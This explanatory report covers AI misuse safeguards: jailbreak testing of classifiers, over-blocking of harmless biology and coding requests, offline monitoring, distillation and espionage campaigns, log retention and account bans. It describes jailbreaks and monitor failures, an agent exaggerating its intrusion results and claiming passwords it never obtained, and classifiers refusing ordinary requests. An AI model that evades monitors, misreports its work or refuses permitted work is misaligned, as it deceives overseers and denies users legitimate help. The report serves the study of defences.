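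The saving in computation is measured against the earlier safeguards. If those added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 study, the new system would add less than 1%. The gain for innocent users is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but in their own comparison the older design's rate was 0.073%. Two of the alternatives they tested refused requests less often than the final system.

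The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. If they had found a second, the system would have scored worse than the two designs listed above it in the table. No attacker found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two ordinary classifiers, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

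A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on a test of graduate-level science. Its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried. The large difference between these two scores suggests that an attacker could find other jailbreaks that reduce the model's accuracy less.

### OpenAI's monitors and what outsiders found

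OpenAI's first stage is a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, not whether it shows signs of harm. If it does concern one of these subjects, a "safety reasoner", a model trained to apply OpenAI's written rules, classifies the type of threat the answer represents, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. A student's question about viruses would probably reach the second stage at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. OpenAI's first stage is therefore simpler, but its second stage has more conversations to check.

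According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two stages together caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases in a test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose hard and borderline cases, so the system may catch a larger share of ordinary misuse. But the company does not report how many harmless conversations the monitor flagged at the same setting, so it is hard to judge how good 80.6% is. It does report that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models, and that this can interfere with harmless use.

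The monitor did worse in cybersecurity, perhaps because checking prompts as well as answers added little. It caught 79.8% on answers and only slightly more overall. In biology, it caught 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on answers and 94.8% overall, so each check seems to have found cases that the other missed.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded in 10% of tasks, and in none after OpenAI strengthened them. This shows that OpenAI blocked a known attack, but it is weak evidence about attacks the company had not yet found.

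AISI tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made fixes in response to each round's findings. In every round reported in the card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

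The AI Security Institute (AISI) could read the safety reasoner's working, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and saw at once which attempts the classifiers had flagged. Criminals would not have this help and would presumably need longer. Still, these findings are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own 0%, because AISI was free to look for new weaknesses. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence for a company's safeguards, and that the company repeat its assessment as new jailbreaks appear.

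OpenAI kept the two-stage design for GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then worked to block them.

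### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Claude Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. To release Fable to the public, Anthropic had to decide which kinds of cybersecurity work to block. It sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
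|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
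| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some blocks occur by mistake |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, although some have legitimate purposes. High-risk dual use is part of the normal work of security professionals, such as the tester hired by the hospital in the invented case. The work is legitimate only if the system's owner has agreed to it, which a classifier can't verify from the conversation.

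The boundaries also depend on things outside the conversation. An analyst taking malware apart, which is benign, might paste in the same code as a criminal debugging it, which is prohibited. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models can't find it, so requests should move into a lower category as competitors' models improve. OpenAI's boundary depends partly on how independently the model works. It allows a person to look for flaws with the model's help but restricts large-scale searches by AI agents to approved users.

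No classifier can judge every request correctly, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. A wider margin makes it less likely that a harmful request will get through. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request slightly past the classifier may unlock only requests in the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by severity partly for this reason.

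Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic expected the extra false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The decision disrupted programmers' work, and the disruption grew when a classifier added after the June 2026 government order began to flag more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a false-positive rate for the cyber classifiers with this announcement, so outsiders can't judge from it how much harmless work the margin affects.

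The company was even more cautious about biology and launched Fable with almost all questions on the subject blocked. Understanding AI gave "What is protein?" as an example of a blocked question. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, this cut biology requests sent to the fallback model by about 85%. The company says the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no comparable figure. The size of the cut suggests that much of the original margin was unnecessary once Anthropic had a better classifier.

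Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable is still not usable for professional drug development. Better classifiers may not solve this. To make some live vaccines, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic parts of snake venom. A capable attacker can describe a weapons project in the same terms. If an honest and a dishonest request contain the same words, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, so the developer has to find out who is asking.

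### How a failing classifier shows

A sudden rise in blocked requests usually points to a fault in the classifier. In the invented example, doubling the amount of misuse would add 9,500 alarms at the first stage, while doubling the false-positive rate would add a million. An automated attack can also cause a rise, but its alarms would probably come from a limited group of accounts. If the new blocks are spread across thousands of unrelated customers doing ordinary work, the developer should suspect its own classifier. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt even work that did not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

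Missed misuse is harder to notice than a wrongly blocked request, because a successful jailbreak may not set off any alarm. Developers therefore rely on outsiders to report it. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Users who are wrongly blocked have a reason to complain, but someone who has found a useful jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret. Complaints alone will therefore make false positives seem more common, relative to misses, than they are.

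An unexplained drop in alarms can also mean that attackers have found a way past the classifier or that an update has broken it, though attackers may just have given up. The developer can send known harmful requests through the live system to check whether it still stops them. OpenAI runs a similar test before release by trying old jailbreaks on each new model.

The test has to cover the whole system, because alarm counts can look normal while harmful text gets through. During the bounty programme for Anthropic's prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the alarm.

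## Finding misuse across conversations and accounts

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can't detect patterns of misuse that appear only across several conversations or accounts. Developers look for these patterns through offline monitoring, the analysis of stored usage after the model has answered. This happens too late to stop the answers being analyzed, but it can let developers end a campaign that might otherwise run for months.

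### Misuse that no single request shows

In 2025, a Russian-speaking group or individual used ChatGPT to develop Windows malware in a campaign OpenAI called ScopeCreep. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025), the operator signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation to make one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. Honest programmers make some of the same requests every day, such as asking for help debugging a web request. Suspending users after repeated alarms would not have helped, because the operator didn't use any account long enough to set off more than one, and a stricter classifier would also have blocked honest programmers.

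An ordinary request can become evidence of fraud when it is repeated. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes operators who used looping scripts to produce résumés with invented work histories and references. A request for one résumé is routine, but a stream of them from one source, each for a different invented person, is suspicious.

Per-account usage limits have a similar weakness. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, or using its answers to train their own models without permission. The companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly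 reach. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

Some misuse also extends beyond any one company's logs. OpenAI warned in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) had already shown experimentally that two models can together complete a harmful task that neither would complete alone. If different companies run the models, each would hold only part of the evidence, and that part might look innocent.

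### From a lead to an attribution

Nobody can compare every account with every other, so an investigation needs a lead. The lead may be a series of classifier alarms or a sudden rise in volume, but many leads come from outside. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a tip from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). It found another scam when the fraudsters happened to text one of its investigators, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT scams range from silly money-making ploys to calculated political meddling*.

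The investigator then looks for other accounts the same actor may run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* lists the signals the company used against the three Chinese firms: IP addresses (which identify an internet connection), technical data attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

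One such signal proves little, but several together can be strong evidence. If the signals are independent, the investigator can multiply them:

odds of a common owner = prior odds × strength of signal 1 × strength of signal 2 × …

The strength of a signal is how many times more often it appears in accounts with the same owner than in unrelated ones. Suppose the odds that two random accounts have the same owner are 1 to 1,000,000. If both connect through the same VPN server (a relay that hides the user's location), a signal with a strength of 100, the odds rise to 1 to 10,000. Nearly identical prompts (strength 1,000) raise them to 1 to 10. If the requests also arrive at the same times (strength 100), the odds become 10 to 1, about a 91% probability.

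These invented figures would mislead an investigator if the signals had a common innocent cause. People who buy access from the same reseller may share a network, a payment card and software without knowing one another. Thousands of people may also have got the same prompt from an online tutorial. The accounts in a cluster can therefore have one owner and many users, some of whom only wanted cheap access.

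This is why someone has to read the material before the developer bans a whole cluster. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) shows what a reviewer can add. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described expert community based in Israel. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues to their origin. OpenAI then checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. An article about Germany mentioned the "Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translation of the Slavic word for "traffic light", the usual nickname for that government.

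OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. It could not determine how a handful of people in Israel, who seem to have represented the institute at conferences, were connected to the operators. OpenAI made this attribution carefully, without naming an employer or claiming that everyone involved knew about the deception.

Readers can't easily compare the companies' levels of confidence. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) described another group of accounts as "likely" Chinese, while Anthropic attributed the distillation campaigns to specific laboratories with "high confidence". US intelligence agencies use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" for 80 to 95%, but the companies may not use the same scale.

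The investigator also has to decide when to ban accounts. An early ban stops some of the harm but warns the operators before the developer has found their other accounts. Waiting may let the developer catch the whole cluster, but the accounts keep working in the meantime. Even a thorough ban may not last. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts in the distillation campaigns, new ones replaced them within hours.

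### Studying usage without reading every chat

Leads such as the Cambodian tip depend on somebody noticing the misuse elsewhere. To find patterns that nobody has reported, a developer has to search its own traffic, which is far too large for people to read. Anthropic published one solution in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio*, named after a system that summarises and groups conversations in several steps:

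1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. The system converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. An algorithm groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
4. A model gives each group a title and description. The system discards groups with too few users, and a further check removes any that still reveal private information.
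5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that staff can move from a broad subject to a narrow one.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose subjects they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the similar prompts across the accounts revealed the network.

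Clio is better at finding common misuse than rare misuse. It discards small groups of conversations, which protects people with unusual problems but also hides an attacker who works alone and never repeats a prompt. Lowering the minimum group size would expose more of these attackers, but also more people with unusual problems. For safety investigations, Anthropic lets a small number of authorised staff trace a suspicious group back to the accounts behind it, so the privacy of the summaries depends partly on who has that permission.

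Anthropic has since added hierarchical summarisation, which it described in *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (2025). A model summarises individual interactions, then summarises those summaries. A reviewer reads the top-level summaries first and opens the details only if something looks wrong. The method suits agents that operate a computer, because hundreds of clicks that look harmless individually may add up to fraud. By August 2025 Anthropic was using both methods in its routine monitoring. OpenAI has also built AI tools for its investigators. It said in 2024 that the tools had cut some steps from days to minutes, though people still had to make the judgements.

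### The extraction of hidden reasoning, July 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the internal record the company's models make as they work through a task. A competitor could use this record to reproduce the models' abilities, possibly without their safeguards.

An effort to copy the capabilities of OpenAI's models began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed more than 4,000 users sending 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. It then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it had fully disrupted by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The 4,000 users averaged fewer than four such requests each over the two days, so a limit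 on each account would hardly have caught them unless it was low enough to interrupt ordinary customers too.

It is unclear when OpenAI noticed the campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the company "first spotted" the activity on 1 July, but OpenAI refers only to the "earliest observed activity" in the first week of July. If Johnson is right, OpenAI watched the campaign or failed to stop it for almost four weeks. If OpenAI noticed the surge on 24 July and then traced the pattern back through its logs, it took about four days to stop the campaign. The second reading seems more natural, but the published dates fit both.

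The start date may also reflect how long OpenAI keeps its logs. By default, it keeps API logs for 30 days, so if the requests came through the API, the logs available on 28 July would have gone back only to 28 June. If there were a few earlier attempts, their text could have been deleted before investigators looked.

The sources also differ on how the figure of 15,000 users arose. Johnson describes a number that climbed until 28 July, which would mean the campaign grew nearly fourfold within days. The Tribune describes a wider cluster that OpenAI uncovered through further investigation, so the campaign may have been that large all along.

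OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, and said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one actor. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and the company told him it would share nothing more "for security reasons". It also did not disclose how often the extraction succeeded, which models the operators targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

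Outside evidence supports part of the account. Independent researchers reported related weaknesses, and OpenAI confirmed them. The researchers had run their own tests in early July, about when the campaign began, so matching requests in a log aren't enough to establish who sent them or why. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot, reporting in September 2026 that the company relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, or about 56 requests per account.

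Anthropic's accusation makes OpenAI's more plausible, but both companies compete with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot inspect their logs. In July, Moonshot denied that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. China's commerce ministry rejected similar US allegations on 9 September, saying they lacked a factual and legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

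Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, disclosed a campaign by a group the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

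Much of this work looked like routine technical tasks when seen one piece at a time, but the overall pattern was easier to recognise. The agents made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and soon corrected it. Outsiders could not have discovered this large error themselves.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 but did not specify what alerted it. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It did not publish a start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attacks had run before Anthropic noticed them.

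Anthropic did not name the victims either. Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the traces (such as server addresses and malware samples) that would let other defenders search their own systems for the same attackers. Without them, the researchers couldn't test the attribution to China. Even Anthropic could not rely on everything in its logs, since Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A transcript in which the agent reports a break-in is therefore weak evidence that one took place.

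### The Russian and Iranian false fronts

The operations that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 left more evidence outside the company's systems. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts from Russia and another from Iran, but did not disclose the number of accounts or who was ultimately behind them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

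The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. The reports described a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, whose employees in Latin America apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one of these events. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

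OpenAI rated the operation 5 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which researchers use to measure the impact of influence campaigns. It had never rated an operation that high before. The rating rests on public comments by politicians, which anyone can look up. The operators' reports are less reliable, because OpenAI could not confirm everything in them and the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

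The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under seven invented bylines in about a dozen outlets. NBC News checked for itself and found that Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's own information placed the account of one invented journalist, supposedly an American, in Iran. The account appeared to be suspended by then, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's screenshots.

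Neither KJZZ nor CNA reports how OpenAI first noticed the two operations. The Russians had effectively given OpenAI a written account of their campaign, and Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that their use of AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught".

Both operations ran for months before the bans. The Iranian articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, about 15 months, although the operators may not have been using ChatGPT when the first ones appeared. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russians claimed to have deceived the Peruvian schools in May 2026, which would mean their operation ran for at least five months.

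### Threat reports as evidence

Reports like these are the main public source on how people misuse AI models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. The figure shows that the company investigates and acts, but we can't use it to work out what share of misuse the company finds, because nobody knows how many networks it missed. The published cases probably overrepresent careless operators, such as those who draft reports to their bosses in ChatGPT, because they are easier to catch.

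Outsiders can correct a report when the evidence is public. In October 2024, OpenAI rated a Russian operation called Stop News at 3 on the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have partnered with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI acknowledged this in a subsequent report. The company had taken the operators' public claims at face value. It seems to have guarded against this mistake in the Russian case of October 2026.

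Those accused of misuse can also respond, though they seldom offer evidence. IBI issued an angry statement about press coverage of OpenAI's findings. But it did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners, and its website still claimed the partnership, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

No outsider could make a comparable correction to the account data in the Moonshot or GTG-1002 cases. An independent auditor with confidential access to the logs could check the links between accounts without publishing anything useful to attackers. Until one does, an attribution to a named company or government deserves less trust than the claim that the developer banned a cluster of accounts.

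### How long developers keep logs

All these investigations depended on stored text. Retention periods vary by company and product, and the table gives the main ones in the companies' published policies in late 2025.

| Developer | Chats in the consumer app | Text sent through the API | Flagged or reviewed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer where security or the law requires it |
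| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | Up to two years; classifier scores up to seven years |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default | 55 days | Up to three years for app chats that human reviewers have seen |

Developers can therefore look much further back in their own apps than in API traffic. An operator who keeps his drafts in ChatGPT may leave a year of evidence there. If he sends the same prompts through the API and no classifier flags them, the developer normally deletes the text after a month.

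Keeping flagged text for longer is a sensible compromise for misuse that gets flagged. It fails for misuse split into harmless parts, because the parts aren't flagged. By the time an outside tip shows that they belong together, the developer may have deleted most of them. The UK government's argument for keeping logs for several months is strongest for this kind of misuse.

Most offline monitoring doesn't cover customers with zero data retention. The developer still knows who pays, where the requests come from and how many there are, but it can't search past prompts for a newly discovered pattern or compare their wording with prompts from other accounts. These customers need approval, which should keep out most criminals. Approval gives less protection if someone steals an approved customer's credentials, or if the misuse comes from one of the customer's users.

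The 30-day retention period that Anthropic introduced with Claude Fable 5 narrows this gap. It is long enough to investigate an event like the July surge in extraction requests, but much shorter than the Iranian campaign.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and almost none of them are misusing the model. Storing their conversations exposes them to curious employees, hackers and courts. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The order applied to new chats until late September and did not cover customers with zero data retention. In November, a judge told the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations as evidence, whether or not the users were suspected of anything.

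Developers reply that they restrict who can read the logs, delete them on a schedule and use automated summaries so that staff see few actual conversations. These measures considerably reduce the risk from employees. They offer less protection against a court order, which can override a deletion schedule, as happened at OpenAI. They also do not satisfy people who object to any inspection, by a machine or a person, and who may stop asking about an embarrassing symptom if they think someone is watching.

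Another reply is that innocent users may be worse off if developers can't look back over past usage. A developer without that ability has to rely more on blocking in real time, and would probably set its classifiers more strictly. A toxicologist might then keep her privacy but have more of her questions blocked. This argument is reasonable for models that could help with serious attacks, but much weaker for less capable models, where missed misuse does less damage and the stored conversations are just as private.

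A developer could also delete the text early and keep only summaries, embeddings and account data for longer. Investigators could still search for patterns months later, but they could no longer read the prompts to check whether an apparent match was innocent. The privacy gain would depend on how detailed the summaries were. A summary such as "asked for medical advice" reveals little, but one detailed enough to link two halves of a weapons project might also identify a patient.

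## Warning, suspending and banning users

Once a classifier or an investigator traces misuse to an account, the developer has to decide what to do about the user. The UK government left this choice to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic now describe their sanctions in some detail, but reveal much less about how often they punish the wrong person.

### From a warning to a ban

A warning tells users that they may have broken a rule and leaves the account working. It does almost no harm to an innocent person and may be enough for someone who didn't know the rule, but it also alerts a determined offender. In its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, OpenAI described software that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings automatically. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may cut off one service or close the whole account.

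The developer can also end the conversation. The user can start another, but loses the context built up over earlier messages, which some jailbreaks depend on. Anthropic's usage policy has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude since 12 November 2026, and ending the chat remains the main sanction for this, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* Anthropic does not know whether Claude can be harmed, so a milder sanction than a ban seems reasonable.

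If the developer suspects misuse but can't show it, it can limit the account's request rate or filter its requests more strictly. A rate limit hampers an automated campaign but barely affects someone who types questions by hand. A stricter filter blocks more borderline requests from that account. The developer should tell users about these restrictions, because they can't contest a restriction they don't know about. Anthropic began to do this after critics objected that Fable 5's answers had been weakened without users being told.

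A suspension either serves as a penalty or gives a reviewer time to read the conversations. A ban can permanently cut the user off from years of stored work.

### Choosing the sanction

OpenAI's 2024 report names the severity of the violation and the user's record as grounds for choosing a sanction. Uploading child sexual abuse material (CSAM) could end an account at once, as could repeatedly uploading other forbidden content. The company also has to consider how sure it is and how much a mistake would cost. A simple rule combines these considerations:

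ban if *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

A company should ban a user only if *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*), where *p* is the probability that the user is guilty, *C* is the harm a ban does to an innocent user, and *H* is the harm it prevents if the user is guilty, beyond what a milder measure would prevent. Suppose a wrongful ban does 3 units of harm. If the suspected offence is spam and a ban would prevent 1 unit, the company should be more than 75% sure of guilt. If the user may be preparing a serious attack and a ban would prevent 1,000 units, the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

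Taken literally, that second result would justify banning more than 300 innocent people to stop one attacker, but the company rarely needs to do this because it can suspend the account for a day while a specialist reads the conversations. A short suspension does little harm to an innocent user, and the company can ban only those users the specialist is convinced are attackers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a similar review for potentially serious real-world harm, in which investigators assess the risk against structured criteria.

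If an offender can open a new account, *H* is small, while an innocent user who accepts the decision still suffers the full loss.

Repeated flags are strong evidence of misuse only if the company considers how many conversations they came from. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, each independently of the others, and the company bans anyone with three flags. After 1,000 harmless conversations, which a heavy user might reach in a few months, about 8% of innocent users would have lost their accounts. If the company required three flags within 300 conversations, about 0.4% of innocent users would reach that threshold in any one stretch of 300.

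In practice, the flags aren't independent. If a toxicologist asks about the same substances every day, ten flags may be hardly better evidence than one, so a person should look at what caused them before software acts on the total.

### The companies' written rules

Under OpenAI's November 2026 procedure for requests for CSAM, as Business Today describes it, ChatGPT ends the chat and displays a warning. A signed-in user can't reopen the chat or find it in the history. In some cases OpenAI also temporarily suspends the account and emails the user the reason, the length of the suspension and the available steps. Acknowledging the warning or filing an appeal does not restore access, but the user can sign in again once the suspension ends unless another restriction applies. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions or, after a separate review, a permanent ban.

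This is milder than the treatment OpenAI described in 2024 for people who upload such material. The difference is defensible because a person who uploads an abuse image already possesses it, while a classifier may have misread a request from a novelist or a child-protection worker. OpenAI also points users to services that help people stop harmful behaviour, and a permanently banned user may be less inclined to follow the link. OpenAI makes reports to the authorities separately.

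The procedure applies to personal accounts in ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, on the web and in the mobile apps. It doesn't yet cover the desktop apps, voice mode, the programming agent Codex, or workspaces for businesses, schools and healthcare. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, ban CSAM across all the company's services, and OpenAI can still close accounts on the excluded products under its general rules. But it hasn't published a sequence of steps for those products.

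For other offences, OpenAI's help page on warnings and closures leaves more to the company's judgement. Some violations bring a warning and a deadline for correcting the problem, while others may lead straight to closure. The listed grounds include fraud, harassment, bypassing security controls and prohibited account sharing. OpenAI adds that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure. It treats suspected break-ins and missed identity checks separately from violations, which is sensible because the owner of a hijacked account is a victim.

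Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives three examples of grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. The location rule applies regardless of what a person asks Claude, so a ban is not in itself evidence that someone tried to do harm. According to Business Today, the policy of 12 November also prohibits the use of Claude by certain entities based in unsupported regions, or majority-owned or controlled from there.

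In the May 2024 version of its general terms of service, Google promises advance notice and a chance to fix the problem where reasonably possible, with exceptions, for instance where a warning would cause harm or compromise an investigation. A Google account often also holds a person's email and photos, so losing the whole account would be far worse than losing access to Gemini.

xAI's model Grok, which people use on the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (Belanger, 2026) reports that X responded in January 2026 by warning users that prompting Grok for illegal material could lead to suspension and legal consequences, and that it announced no fix to the model. Suspensions can deter some users from requesting such images, but they don't make the model less able to produce them.

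### Business customers and their users

A business account may represent thousands of people, most of whom don't know what the others are doing, whereas a consumer account usually represents one person. The contracts also differ. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals, while separate business terms govern the API and ChatGPT Enterprise.

Anthropic warns API customers based on continuing levels of violation across their entire API account. It doesn't publish these levels or explain whether they are totals or shares of traffic. The difference matters to large customers. If one request in 100,000 breaks the rules, a firm that sends 10 million requests a month will produce 100 violations, and a firm that sends 100,000 will produce one. Under a limit of 50 violations a month, only the large firm would get a warning, even though its users behave no worse.

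A developer can block a single end user of a customer's product only if the customer attaches user identifiers to its requests, as OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* tells API customers to do. Otherwise, when one user misuses the model, the developer may have to suspend the customer's entire account, which punishes people who had no part in the misuse and could not have prevented it.

A blocked individual has no contract with the developer and may not know which company made the decision. In the invented case, a wrongly blocked subscriber to the coding assistant would have to persuade the software firm, which could look up the name behind the identifier and check the story. Even if the firm were convinced, the block would stay, because OpenAI can't currently lift one for a single person. A developer's business customers know their users better than it does, but they also have a commercial reason to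 side with people who pay them, so the developer can't leave enforcement entirely to them.

Some firms mainly resell access to other companies' models. From 20 November 2026, any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models needs OpenAI's prior approval. An app that uses a model to power its own features does not need approval for that reason alone. The rule makes it simpler for OpenAI to close an unapproved reseller's accounts, because it no longer has to prove that the reseller's customers did anything harmful.

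Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity while its members' accounts remain in good standing. Members see the hold when they log in and can request a review. A hold can still halt a firm's work. *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), on the Chinese portal 新浪网, mentions a company with three million users that lost access to Claude overnight, but the story is hard to check because it does not name the company.

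### What the published counts show

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. Anthropic (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and Anthropic (2026) covers the first half of 2026. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign against unexplained bans, reproduces the company's counts of appeals and reversals for late 2025. The last two columns are calculated from these rounded figures.

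| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as share of appeals | Overturned, as share of bans |
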